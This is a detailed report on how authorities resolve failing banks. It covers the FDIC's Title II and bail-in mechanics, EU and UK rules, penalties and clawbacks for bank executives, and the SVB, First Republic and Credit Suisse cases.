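The FDIC plans to return the company to private ownership by exchanging new securities for old claims. Independent experts estimate what the restructured business is worth. The successor company issues shares and bonds, which the receivership distributes to the former bondholders and other creditors in order of rank. The FDIC expects the process to take at least nine months, partly because the successor company needs audited accounts before it can issue securities to the public.

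The plan works only if the parent has enough long-term debt to absorb the losses. Under a Federal Reserve rule in effect since 2017, the eight most important US groups must keep a minimum amount of equity and long-term debt at the parent. Long-term debt suits this purpose because its holders cannot demand their money back when they hear bad news. The same rule bars the parent from borrowing short-term from outsiders and caps its other unsecured debts at 5% of its loss-absorbing capacity. Regulators also limit how much of each other's loss-absorbing debt the largest groups can hold, so that one failure does not weaken the rest.

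Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on prices or interest rates, pose another danger. The other parties often have the right to cancel these contracts if the parent fails, and mass cancellations could force asset sales at low prices. Title II suspends that right for one business day, which gives the FDIC time to move the contracts, or the parent's guarantees of them, to the bridge company.

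If the losses exceed the parent's resources, some subsidiaries may need their own insolvency proceedings. The approach is also less suited to regional banking groups, which usually do nearly all their business inside the bank. The FDIC would generally put that bank into an ordinary receivership and leave the parent to the bankruptcy courts.

Keeping the subsidiaries open can protect the people they have injured, because those people have claims against companies that stay in business and pay their debts. Someone with a claim against the parent would have to wait in the receivership with the bondholders. This protection depends on the group's structure. If one company employed the staff, signed the contracts and issued all the shares and debt, its injured customers and its bondholders would be creditors of the same firm.

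### A $12 billion loss

A hypothetical banking group has $100 billion in assets. Its subsidiaries owe $82 billion to depositors and others whom the authorities want to protect. The parent owes $10 billion to long-term bondholders, and shareholders have $8 billion of equity. The group then loses $12 billion (figures in billions of dollars):

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
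| Assets | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Protected liabilities | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Long-term parent debt | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | −4 | 6 |

The shareholders bear the first $8 billion of the loss, which wipes out their shares. The bondholders, who are owed $10 billion, bear the remaining $4 billion. The authority writes off that much of their debt and converts the other $6 billion into shares, which make up all the equity of the restructured group. The bondholders now own a business with a net worth of $6 billion, so they keep 60% of their value. Depositors lose nothing, and the group's equity is 6.8% of its assets, compared with 8% before.

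The 60% figure assumes that the new shares sell for their accounting value. Shares in a bank that has just failed may sell for much less. If they were worth half that value, the bondholders would have only 30% of their money. If the business later recovered, the bondholders would get the gains, not the original shareholders.

A loss of $18 billion would use up all the shares and all the debt. The group would have $82 billion of assets, $82 billion of liabilities and no equity, so it could not safely reopen. With a larger loss, the assets would not fully cover even the protected liabilities. The parent therefore needs enough debt to absorb the losses and still have some left to convert into new equity.

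### Bail-in in the European Union and Britain

European authorities can put a bank into resolution if it is failing or likely to fail, no private solution would save it in a reasonable time, and resolution is in the public interest. A bank is failing or likely to fail if it has broken the conditions of its license seriously enough to lose it, owes more than it owns, or cannot pay its debts, or if any of these will probably happen soon. A bank that needs exceptional public support also meets this condition. Resolution is in the public interest if ordinary insolvency would endanger aims such as financial stability, essential banking services or the protection of public money.

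The authority then imposes losses in this order:

1. Ordinary shares
2. Additional Tier 1 instruments, mostly bonds that convert or lose value when the bank's capital runs low
3. Tier 2 instruments, which are longer-term subordinated debts
4. Other subordinated debts
5. Other unsecured debts that the law does not exempt, in their usual insolvency order

The resolution authority moves down the list only as far as it needs to. The last group can include deposits above the guaranteed limit, although those held by individuals and small businesses rank ahead of ordinary bonds.

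EU law exempts insured deposits, debts backed by collateral, and assets the bank holds for its clients. It also exempts very short-term debts to other banks and payment systems, employees' fixed pay, and bills from suppliers the bank needs to operate daily. Taxes and social security contributions are exempt if national law gives them priority, as the European Banking Authority's *Exception to the scope of the bail-in tool* confirms. Britain adopted a similar list while it was an EU member.

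Bail-in can apply to damages claims. According to an EU regulation reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, it can apply to every liability that the law does not expressly exclude. PwC's *CMDI-Paket* reports that a reform the EU adopted in 2026 expressly includes claims whose size is still uncertain, and that the authority must estimate their value as well as it can. Most of the reform's rules apply from May 2028.

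In exceptional cases, a resolution authority can spare other liabilities. According to the European Banking Authority, the resolution authority can spare a debt if it cannot convert it in a reasonable time, or if converting it would destroy so much value that other creditors would lose more. It can also spare a debt if doing so is strictly necessary to keep essential services running or to prevent panic from spreading. None of these grounds concerns whether the creditor agreed to take a risk, so a software supplier may be exempt because the bank needs its services, while a person the bank has injured is not.

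### How much debt a bank must have

If damages claims can bear losses, the best protection for injured people is a thick layer of shares and debt that ranks below their claims. EU law requires banks to maintain such a layer. Under the directive (text on EUR-Lex), a bank that authorities plan to resolve must have enough to cover its likely losses and then restore the capital it needs to keep its license and stay in business.

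For the largest banks, shares and subordinated debt must generally equal at least 8% of total liabilities and capital. The hypothetical group would need $8 billion to meet this part of the rule. It has $18 billion if its bondholders rank below its other creditors.

In Britain, such debt must have at least a year to run, so that it is still outstanding when the authority needs it. Whether a bank needs this debt depends largely on its size. Since January 2026, banks with more than £40 billion in assets should expect the Bank of England to plan for a bail-in. For banks with £25 billion to £40 billion, it chooses between a bail-in and a sale. Smaller banks will usually go through a special insolvency procedure, which pays insured depositors first or moves their accounts to another bank.

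Smith describes large banks with this debt as insuring themselves against failure. Investors agree in advance to bear the losses, and they can demand a higher interest rate from a bank that takes more risk. Small banks would find it expensive to issue such bonds. A British law passed in 2025 instead lets the deposit protection scheme pay to recapitalize a failed small bank and recover the cost from the industry.

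### Compensation for creditors who lose too much

Bail-in takes property from investors before any court has declared the firm insolvent. To protect them, EU and British law guarantee that no creditor will be worse off than in an ordinary insolvency. After the resolution, an independent valuer estimates what each class of shareholders and creditors would have received in insolvency proceedings. Anyone who did worse in the resolution receives the difference. In Britain, the Treasury pays the compensation and later recovers it from the industry. In the euro area, the Single Resolution Fund, which banks finance, pays it.

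In the example above, bondholders received shares worth $6 billion. If a liquidation had raised only $85 billion from the group's assets, $82 billion would have gone to the protected creditors, leaving $3 billion for bondholders. They did better in the bail-in, so they would get no compensation. They would have a claim only if an insolvency would have preserved more than $88 billion, which is unlikely when a bank has to sell its assets in a hurry.

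Resolution is more complicated when the authority wants to spare some creditors but not others of the same rank. Suppose $2 billion of the $82 billion is damages claims that rank equally with the bonds. If the authority treats both groups alike, they share the $4 billion loss and keep two-thirds of what they are owed. The injured people would then have bank shares worth about $1.33 billion instead of $2 billion in cash.

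The authority might decide to spare them. They would keep their full $2 billion, and the bondholders would again keep $6 billion of their $10 billion. Whether the bondholders have a complaint depends on what an insolvency would have produced:

| Value of the assets in an insolvency | Bondholders' share in an insolvency | Bondholders' share after bail-in | Compensation due |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88 billion | $6.67 billion | $6 billion | $0.67 billion |
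| $85 billion | $4.17 billion | $6 billion | None |

An orderly resolution can preserve value that a liquidation would destroy. The authority can use that extra value to favor injured people without leaving the bondholders worse off than in a liquidation. If a liquidation would have preserved just as much, somebody has to compensate the bondholders for the extra amount paid to injured people.

A simpler solution is to make the bonds rank below the damages claims from the start. The bondholders would then be entitled to no more than $6 billion even if an insolvency preserved all $88 billion. Similarly, EU law lets authorities require banks to issue more subordinated debt when ordinary bonds have the same rank as exempt liabilities and the bondholders might therefore lose more than they would in an insolvency. The authorities must examine this risk if exempt debts make up more than 10% of a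 class.

### Banco Popular

The Single Resolution Board, which handles the failure of the euro area's largest banks, applied these rules to the Spanish bank Banco Popular in June 2017. After customers had withdrawn large sums, the European Central Bank declared Banco Popular failing or likely to fail. On June 7, the board cancelled the bank's shares and wrote off its most junior bonds. It converted the Tier 2 debt into new shares and sold them to Santander, a larger Spanish bank, for €1.

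Investors lost Popular shares worth around €1.3 billion on the stock market that day and about €1.9 billion in subordinated and convertible bonds, according to Euronews (2022). Depositors and ordinary bondholders lost nothing. The board combined a sale with its power to write down capital and did not use the full bail-in tool, which can also apply to ordinary debts.

Many investors sued, but in June 2022 the EU's General Court upheld the resolution. The board had relied on a hasty valuation about which the valuer had expressed reservations, but the court accepted that some uncertainty was unavoidable in the time available. It also found that the investors' loss of property was justified and proportionate.

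A second dispute concerned compensation. The accounting firm Deloitte had estimated what investors would have received if Popular had gone through ordinary insolvency. The affected shareholders and creditors could comment on its report, as CDE Almería, a Spanish university's European documentation center, explains. The board concluded that they would have done no better in insolvency and were owed nothing. Investors argued that Deloitte was biased and that the board had denied them a fair hearing. The General Court rejected both arguments in November 2023, as Euronews (2023) reported. The share price before the failure did not help their case, because the test compares what investors received in resolution with what they would have received in insolvency.

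Other investors claimed that Popular had misled them into buying its securities and sought their money back from Santander. The EU's highest court ruled in May 2022 that shareholders could not bring such claims after the resolution. In September 2024 it applied the same rule to people whose subordinated bonds had become shares before the bank failed. If these investors could recover what they had paid, Santander would bear the losses that the resolution had imposed on them.

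By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Banco Popular* (2025) that investors who had sued before June 7, 2017 can enforce their claims against Santander even if they had not yet won a judgment. The court reasoned that a buyer can find out about pending lawsuits before it makes an offer, and that banks must consider such lawsuits when preparing their accounts. Two people who relied on the same misleading document could therefore have different rights because one sued earlier.

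These rulings concern investors seeking to undo their purchases of the bank's securities. They do not bar claims by customers whom the bank harmed in other ways. Popular continued to exist under its new owner, and the resolution canceled only its shares and junior debt, so its other creditors kept their claims. Those included any damages claims, which could have been written down if the losses had been larger.

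### Where the cash comes from

Bail-in reduces what a company owes without bringing in any money. The banking law scholar Arthur Wilmarth, writing in *American Banker*, considers this a serious flaw in the FDIC's plan. Canceling bonds raises the parent's equity in the accounts, but the subsidiaries still need cash to pay depositors, staff and trading partners.

After the bail-in, the hypothetical group has $6 billion of equity but no more cash than it had the day before. It no longer pays interest on its old bonds, which saves $500 million a year if the rate was 5%. But if it has $10 billion of cash and customers try to withdraw $15 billion on Monday morning, that saving will not cover the $5 billion shortfall. Popular's immediate problem was also a shortage of cash. Writing off its junior debt did not supply any, but the sale gave it the backing of a larger bank.

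The FDIC agrees that the bridge company will need cash and expects to get it from several sources. It would start with private lenders, who should be more willing to lend once the company has ample capital. The largest groups must also keep cash and easily sold assets ready for a resolution, some at their main subsidiaries and some available to send wherever needed. In September 2017, the eight largest US groups had about $2.3 trillion of these liquid assets, according to the U.S. Treasury. On average, they held more than 120% of what regulators required to cover a month of severe withdrawals.

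If these sources are not enough, the FDIC can use the Treasury credit line. For the hypothetical group, it could borrow up to $10 billion immediately. Once it had valued the assets at $88 billion, the limit would rise to $79.2 billion if all of them were available for repayment. That would cover a very large run, so the law gives the FDIC access to enough cash in most cases.

Wilmarth doubts that officials would be willing to use Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Orderly Liquidation Fund has no money of its own, because lobbyists for the big banks defeated proposals to make the banks pay into it in advance. The FDIC would have to ask the Treasury to borrow the money, which would add to the federal debt and look to many voters like a bailout. He suspects this concern helped persuade regulators not to use Title II for Silicon Valley Bank's parent in 2023.

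Private lending also depends partly on the public money. One reason the FDIC expects lenders to trust the bridge company is that the Treasury credit line would back it. If lenders doubted that officials would use the credit line, they might refuse to lend just when the company needed the money.

Advance payments by large banks would partly answer this objection. The FDIC could draw on the fund in the first few days without asking the Treasury to borrow, and riskier firms could pay more. But to replace the credit line, the fund could need as much as $1.8 trillion for a group with $2 trillion of assets, under the same 90% limit. Britain may still need public money too. The Bank of England expects shareholders and unsecured creditors to bear losses first, but Smith acknowledges that a severe case could require temporary access to public funds.

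## Removing managers and recovering money from them

The order of payment makes a failed bank's shareholders bear losses, but it doesn't recover the salary and bonuses its managers have already collected. The authorities have to use separate legal powers to penalize managers, each with its own standard of proof.

### Dismissal, bans and limits on severance

Dismissal is the easiest penalty to impose because the FDIC controls the bank once it is receiver and doesn't have to prove that a manager did anything wrong.

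A dismissed manager can join another bank unless a regulator bans them from the industry. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), the regulator must prove three things:

- The manager broke the law, followed an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank.
- This harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the manager.
- The manager was dishonest, or showed willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

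Ordinary carelessness does not meet the last condition, so a ban is easier to obtain for fraud than for bad risk management. Regulators also rarely use their power to act against mismanagement. *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026) cites research by Da Lin and Lev Menand showing that the Federal Reserve rarely holds directors and officers accountable for mismanagement.

Another law, 12 U.S.C. 1828(k), lets the FDIC block "golden parachutes," payments that a troubled bank makes to departing managers. The FDIC does not need to show misconduct. Its rules exempt ordinary pensions, and it can approve severance for someone the bank hired to rescue it. Blocking these payments does not recover bonuses that managers received in earlier years.

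### Suing for damages

Under 12 U.S.C. 1821(k), the FDIC can sue a failed bank's directors and officers for losses caused by gross negligence or worse. State law defines gross negligence, usually as something close to reckless disregard of an obvious and serious risk. The Supreme Court held in *Atherton v. FDIC* (1997) that this federal standard is only a minimum, so the FDIC can sue for ordinary negligence where state law makes managers liable for it.

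A manager's standard of care can depend on the state and the job. In February 2026, a federal judge ruled that bank officers can be liable for ordinary negligence under California law, while the business judgment rule protects directors (Bloomberg Tax, *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield*, 2026). Under that rule, courts generally do not second-guess decisions that directors made honestly and with proper information.

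### The missing clawback

A clawback recovers pay that managers have already received. In a Title II resolution, the FDIC can sue senior executives and directors "substantially responsible" for the failure and recover up to two years of their pay, or more in cases of fraud. The FDIC's rule, *Recoupment of compensation from senior executives and directors* (eCFR), defines people as substantially responsible if they failed to act with ordinary care and the resulting loss materially contributed to the failure. The chair, chief executive and chief financial officer are presumed responsible unless they show that they did their jobs properly. This presumption does not apply to executives hired in the two years before the failure to stop the company's decline.

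The FDIC has no equivalent to the Title II clawback when it resolves an ordinary bank. It can sue for the losses a manager caused, but it cannot recover a bonus just because the manager was careless and the bank failed. The clawback has never been used, because no company has been resolved under Title II.

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. Its former chief executive, Gregory Becker, later acknowledged in court that he had received multimillion-dollar payouts and sold nearly $30 million in stock while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management, according to Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*. If the FDIC had resolved the bank's parent under Title II, it could have tried to recover his pay and stock profits from the preceding two years. But the parent went through ordinary bankruptcy,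 where that power did not apply.

Other clawback laws do not fill the gap. Companies listed on a stock exchange must recover incentive pay awarded on the basis of materially misstated accounts, even if the executive was not at fault. But a bank can fail with accurate accounts, and Logue and colleagues count only 622 publicly traded banks among the 4,348 insured institutions in the United States.

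Congress has considered several bills to give the FDIC this power. The RECOUP Act of 2023 would have covered banks with more than $10 billion in assets. It would have let the FDIC recover two years of bonuses, stock awards, severance and profits from share sales, but not ordinary salary, according to a markup of the statute by the law firm Davis Polk (2023). The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 21–2, but it never became law.

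Two more bills followed in March 2026. The Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act (S. 4050) would require the FDIC to recover all or part of the last three years' pay from executives of failed banks with at least $10 billion in assets, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Bipartisan group of senators re-introduce banker clawback legislation* (2026). It would not have applied to United Fidelity, which was too small. Congress Docket's *Failed Bank Executives Accountability and Consequences Act* (2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 7886, that would add bans and fines for executives whose negligence caused a loss. Both bills were still in committee in June.

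### How much the FDIC recovers

The FDIC sued directors and officers over about 29% of the 510 bank failures between 2007 and 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Gruenberg Sees Declines in FDIC D&O Claims* (2015). That figure understates how often they faced claims, because many claims settle before the FDIC sues. By early 2014, directors and officers had agreed to pay $120 million to settle lawsuits and another $314 million to settle claims that never reached court, according to The D&O Diary's *Cornerstone Research FDIC lawsuits continue to mount* (2014).

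The sums recovered from directors and officers are small next to the losses. The FDIC's *2024 professional liability program annual report* puts them at $1.33 billion between 2007 and 2023, less than the $1.83 billion that United Fidelity's failure alone is expected to cost the insurance fund. They made up only 29% of what the FDIC recovered through its professional liability program in those years. Claims over mortgage-backed securities brought in $2.07 billion, and most of the rest came from accountants, other professionals and insurers.

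Even a large settlement may cover little of the damage. In 2012, 11 former officers and directors of Downey Savings, a California institution that failed in 2008, settled for $31.96 million. That was less than 6% of the $565.4 million that the FDIC estimated the fund lost from the failure. Still, the program recovered $3.62 for every dollar it spent between 1986 and 2012.

Much of the money comes from directors' and officers' insurance, which covers managers' legal costs and damages when someone sues them over their work. When a bank fails, the FDIC typically notifies the insurer before the policy expires. The FDIC weighs the likely recovery against the cost of a lawsuit, and the policy limit is often the largest sum available. Insurance Journal (2012) found that the FDIC's early lawsuits after the financial crisis mainly sought money from these policies rather than from executives personally.

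Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, had examined 82 FDIC settlements with directors and officers by early 2014, and 39 of them required the directors and officers to pay something themselves. This contradicts the argument by Logue and colleagues that the FDIC pursues managers only as far as insurance will cover the whole payment. The FDIC's totals do not separate managers' own payments from their insurers', so the managers in those 39 settlements may still have paid little.

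*Professional Liability Annual Report for 2025*, an internal FDIC memo (Coates, 2026), describes the primary purpose of the professional liability program as recovering funds for receiverships. The FDIC's approach makes sense for that purpose, because an insurer can usually pay more than a manager can. But a manager who expects the insurer to pay has less reason to be careful.

### The lawsuit against Silicon Valley Bank's leaders

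During the pandemic, Silicon Valley Bank's deposits grew rapidly, and it invested much of the money in long-term bonds at low fixed rates. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The FDIC initially estimated that the failure would cost the insurance fund $20 billion, as Carpenter and Contino report, partly because regulators chose to protect every depositor.

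On January 16, 2025, the FDIC sued six former executives, including Becker, and 11 former directors for billions of dollars, alleging gross negligence and breaches of duty. In Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025), lawyers for Laura Izurieta, the former chief risk officer, called it "outrageous" to include her and said she had given sound advice and left her post almost a year before the collapse.

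Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case on October 23, 2025. She found that the FDIC had alleged enough about the defendants' handling of interest rate and other risks for the suit to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). That is the latest reported ruling. The case was still pending at the end of August 2026, and no court has ordered any of the 17 defendants to pay.

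A separate case has produced much more detailed findings. The bank's parent had about $2 billion on deposit at the bank, and the FDIC refused to release it. A trust that took over the bankrupt parent's claims sued for $1.71 billion. The FDIC replied that the parent owed it more than that, because the parent had helped its own officers mismanage the bank.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled for the FDIC on August 28, 2026, after a 12-day trial, in a 206-page opinion that Legge summarizes in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*. She found that officers kept buying long-term securities in 2021 even though they knew the bank was already exceeding its own limits on interest rate risk. They never produced the plan the bank's policy required for bringing the risk back down. The judge accepted an expert's estimate that these purchases cost the bank at least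 $4.52 billion.

The officers had also canceled hedges, contracts that protected the bank against rising interest rates, at a cost of about $636 million. In December 2022, when the bank had very little equity left, they recommended that it pay its parent a $294 million dividend. The judge concluded that they had put the parent's short-term profits and share price ahead of the bank's safety, and that this had increased their own pay. Daniel Beck, the chief financial officer, received his largest cash bonus, about $1.4 million, in 2021.

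Her findings do not decide the case against the 17. She also found that the directors had not been grossly negligent in approving the dividend, which may help some of them. Unless the trust wins on appeal, the parent's creditors will lose $1.71 billion under the ruling, which does not require the officers whose conduct she criticized to pay anything.

### Whether penalties make managers more careful

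Logue and colleagues want to penalize executives whose negligence substantially increases the risk of bank failure. They argue that deposit insurance encourages risk-taking because its premiums only roughly reflect a bank's risks. The premium formula did not account for Silicon Valley Bank's poor management of interest rate risk or its dependence on depositors from one industry. Supervisors can miss such problems too, so the threat of a later penalty should give executives their own reason to fix them.

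The penalty would normally equal five years of total pay, roughly the length of a business cycle, and would triple for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. An executive earning $2 million a year could lose $10 million, or $30 million if the penalty tripled. It would apply if the bank failed or needed an emergency rescue of its own. Insurance would not be allowed to cover it. The FDIC would not have to prove that the bank would have survived if the executive had been careful.

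The proposal relies on negligence because no executive could pay for the collapse of a large bank. Suppose an executive can lose at most $20 million if the bank fails. A hedge that cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 2% would reduce the executive's expected loss by at most $600,000, but buying it would reduce the executive's bonus by $800,000.

| Expected penalty | Without the hedge | With the hedge | Saving from hedging |
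|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pays after any failure | $1 million | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Executive pays only if negligent | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

If an executive has to pay after any failure, buying the hedge saves them $600,000 in expected penalties, which is less than the bonus they lose by buying it. If they have to pay only when they were negligent, and failing to hedge counts as negligence, buying the hedge removes all risk of a penalty, and the saving exceeds the lost bonus. A negligence rule can therefore motivate an executive who could never pay for all the damage.

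This works only if enforcement is likely. If just 29% of failures led to a penalty, the same share that led to FDIC lawsuits, the expected penalty without the hedge would fall to $290,000. The executive would then keep the bonus and skip the hedge. Insurance would further weaken the incentive to hedge.

There is little evidence that such penalties work. Logue and colleagues cite studies finding that companies that chose to include clawbacks in executives' contracts tended to take less risk, and that those with stricter clawbacks tended to manage risk better. But companies that were already cautious may be more likely to adopt clawbacks, and companies rarely enforce them. The studies also do not test whether the threat of an FDIC lawsuit makes bankers more careful. The case for the proposed penalty rests mostly on economic theory, and the five-year figure is offered as a placeholder until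 research can establish a better one.

### Hindsight, insurance and recruitment

A risky decision can look careless after a bank has failed even if it seemed reasonable at the time. Silicon Valley Bank's former parent made this argument at the 2026 trial, according to *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits* (Sanneh, 2026). *Strict liability for bank leadership* (2024), by the law firm Davis Polk, raises the related objection that the RECOUP Act's clawback could penalize executives who were not at fault.

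Logue and colleagues would limit this danger by comparing executives with their peers at other banks and looking for failures to manage well-known risks. Their examples include removing hedges while rates are rising and repeatedly ignoring warnings from auditors or supervisors. The August ruling suggests that courts can apply such a test. Judge Freeman relied heavily on limits that the bank had set for itself and its officers knowingly exceeded, so she did not have to judge their decisions only by the results. Judging an executive fairly would be harder without a written limit or accepted practice.

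Insurance can provide money to recover from executives, but it also weakens the deterrent against carelessness. Federal law bars banks from buying insurance that covers civil fines on their executives, but it does not clearly stop executives from buying their own, and few states have settled whether such policies are valid. Banning these policies would make penalties hurt more, but it would also remove a source of money if the ban applied to coverage for damages as well as fines. A government could avoid this problem by letting insurers pay damages to the receiver while making executives pay a separate penalty out of their own earnings.

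Executives could try to avoid a penalty based on their pay by asking for more money early in their contracts or retiring before their decisions cause trouble. Logue and colleagues would therefore apply the penalty to former executives too, and let regulators look back further than five years when necessary. Capping the penalty creates a weakness that is harder to fix, because once failure looks likely, executives who already face the maximum have little more to lose from a desperate gamble.

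Harsh penalties could also drive away people the bank needs. If executives had to pay after every failure, few qualified people would take the job, and hardly anyone would join a bank already in trouble. A negligence rule reduces this problem because careful executives can expect to keep their money, though they may still worry that a court will wrongly find them negligent. The FDIC's exceptions for people hired to rescue a failing firm serve the same purpose. An authority that took over an AI developer might need similar exceptions, since it could depend on some of the existing leaders to run the developer's systems safely.

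## How often authorities have used these powers, and why they hold back

US authorities have put thousands of banks into receivership, but as of Zhang's 2026 review, they had never used Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. He finds that at least one American bank has failed every year since 1933 except 2005, 2006, 2018, 2021 and 2022. In about 71% of the failures, another bank bought the business. In most of the others, the FDIC paid off the depositors.

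Authorities rarely hesitate to use these powers on small banks. Since 2010, 373 banks with less than $10 billion in assets have failed, and according to Zhang none received special treatment. The two that failed in 2025 each had less than $65 million in assets (American Banker, *Small bank failure drip persists as FDIC fast tracks sales*). United Fidelity was the seventh bank to fail in 2026 (Duster, 2026, *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024*).

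The largest firms have planned extensively for failure, but authorities have rarely put those plans into practice. Between July 2012 and December 2023, 163 institutions filed 914 living wills, which are plans for how they could fail safely. An early government review found that preparing them cost each firm between $500,000 and $105 million a year. In the spring of 2023, three large American banks and one giant Swiss bank collapsed within two months, giving the authorities a chance to use their plans.

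### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it needed to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses. Its depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and California regulators closed it two days later. More than 90% of its deposits had been uninsured at the end of 2022.

Carpenter and Contino note that the FDIC at first expected to liquidate the bank and pay only insured depositors in full. If uninsured depositors still held about 90% of deposits, they would have borne roughly $18 billion of the failure's cost, which the FDIC later estimated at $20 billion.

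New York regulators closed Signature Bank on Sunday, March 12. By that evening, the government had used the systemic risk exception to promise protection for every depositor at both banks. The exception lets the FDIC ignore the least-cost test when following it would seriously damage the economy or the financial system. It requires the same approvals from the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary as a Title II resolution, so the approval requirements cannot explain why officials chose the exception over Title II.

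Shareholders of both banks lost everything despite the exception. Since 2010 it has applied only to banks already in receivership, so officials cannot use it to keep a failing bank open under its old shareholders. The FDIC moved the deposits to two bridge banks, which opened on Monday, and sold most of the business about two weeks later.

Uninsured customers of a small bank can expect much less protection than those of a large one. When the Georgia bank failed in May 2026, its uninsured customers had to wait for an advance dividend, according to American Banker's *Georgia lender's demise marks second bank fails this year*. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured customers had access to all their money on the first business day after it closed.

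Other banks paid for the protection of Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors, which Wilmarth estimates cost the insurance fund $19.2 billion. The law requires the FDIC to recover such losses through a special charge, which it imposed on banks with more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits. Those banks had not caused the loss, but they probably benefited most from the guarantee, because it gave their own large depositors less reason to leave.

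The Federal Reserve also announced a program that lent to banks for up to a year against eligible assets. It was open to sound banks as well as weak ones, and it closed to new borrowers after a year.

### First Republic

First Republic stayed open until May 1, when California regulators closed it and JPMorgan Chase bought all its deposits and nearly all its assets. The FDIC agreed to share losses on some of the loans. It did not need the systemic risk exception, because it could accept JPMorgan's bid under the ordinary least-cost test.

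| | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature Bank | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $209 billion | Over $100 billion | $233 billion |
| Buyer | First Citizens | Flagstar | JPMorgan Chase |
| Systemic risk exception | Yes | Yes | No |
| First estimate of the fund's loss | $20 billion | $2.5 billion | $13 billion |

Wilmarth nevertheless counts First Republic among the bailouts of 2023, since its uninsured depositors also lost nothing. But First Republic was legally different, because a buyer wanted its deposits enough to offer to take the whole bank at the least cost to the FDIC. Officials had promised to protect uninsured depositors at the other two banks before they found a buyer.

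Only months before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank filed a resolution plan that proposed selling the bank whole or in parts. The FDIC did put the bank into receivership, remove its owners and sell it, but officials abandoned the rule that uninsured depositors share the losses. Zhang's claim that regulators "threw out the resolution playbook" therefore goes a little too far.

### The cost of leaving out the parent company

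Silicon Valley Bank had a parent company, so officials could have considered Title II. Signature and First Republic had none, so Title II could not apply to them. Wilmarth wants Congress to close this gap. He also argues that leaving Silicon Valley Bank's parent to ordinary bankruptcy made the failure more expensive.

Under Title II, the FDIC would have controlled the parent and could have sold its valuable securities and venture capital businesses. The parent could not have reclaimed its deposit of about $1.9 billion. Only large financial groups would have covered any shortfall, whereas some smaller banks also paid the special charge. Wilmarth thinks officials wanted to avoid borrowing from the Treasury, which would have come during a fight in Congress over the federal debt limit.

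In August 2026, a federal judge let the FDIC keep the disputed deposit. If that ruling survives any appeal, the fund will not lose the money, though it will have paid legal fees and faced three years of uncertainty.

The money from selling the businesses, however, would have gone to the parent's creditors, so the fund would have gained only if it had its own claim against the parent. The judge's finding that the parent had helped its officers mismanage the bank suggests that the fund had such a claim. Nobody has shown how much the fund could have collected, and the parent's bondholders would have competed for the same money.

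### Credit Suisse

Swiss officials had a plan for Credit Suisse that resembled the FDIC's plan for large American groups. A year before the bank collapsed, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, approved its emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement." Zhang cites a review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that found Swiss officials could have carried out the resolution if they had wanted to.

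On March 19, 2023, Swiss officials arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to take over Credit Suisse. The Swiss National Bank provided about $108 billion in emergency funding, according to Zhang, and the government offered to cover about $10 billion of losses. Officials did not let Credit Suisse's shareholders vote on the deal.

According to Family Wealth Report, UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders CHF 3 billion, while FINMA canceled CHF 16.5 billion of Credit Suisse's Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds. These bonds normally rank ahead of shares, but that order did not apply because Credit Suisse never entered resolution. If the CHF 3 billion had gone to the bondholders, they would have recovered about 18% of their money and the shareholders would have received nothing.

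Officials spared Credit Suisse's other bail-in bonds because they feared that imposing losses on their holders would spread panic and that customers might not trust a restructured bank on its own. They also worried about the mechanics of a bail-in, which no one had tried on a bank of this size. Instead, they arranged a merger before markets opened on Monday.

### The fight over the bonds

The bondholders won their first important ruling on October 1, 2025, when Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a test case. The bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a specified event, and the court found that this event had not occurred. According to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), the court also found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements in March 2023.

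FINMA had relied partly on an emergency clause that the government wrote days before the write-off. The court held the clause unconstitutional. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the clause did not specify when FINMA could cancel capital, which bonds it could cancel or how much. The court found that FINMA had unlawfully infringed the bondholders' property rights, but did not order compensation.

FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal, describing the write-off as part of a package to stabilize the bank. UBS also appealed. The Federal Administrative Court put the other bondholders' cases on hold until the Federal Supreme Court rules (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has suspended the effect of the October judgment, so the bonds remain canceled. Some investors have also brought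 claims against Switzerland under international investment treaties.

Bondholders and other claimants have done worse since then:

- In March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to give three bondholders confidential documents about FINMA's discussions with UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026).
- In July, a New York appeals court rejected an appeal by bondholders suing over the takeover, as Frank (2026), in *CS-Übernahme*, reports.
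- By September, the Supreme Court had dismissed another claim for damages against the Swiss state. Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, describe the decision as upholding the use of emergency powers in the rescue.

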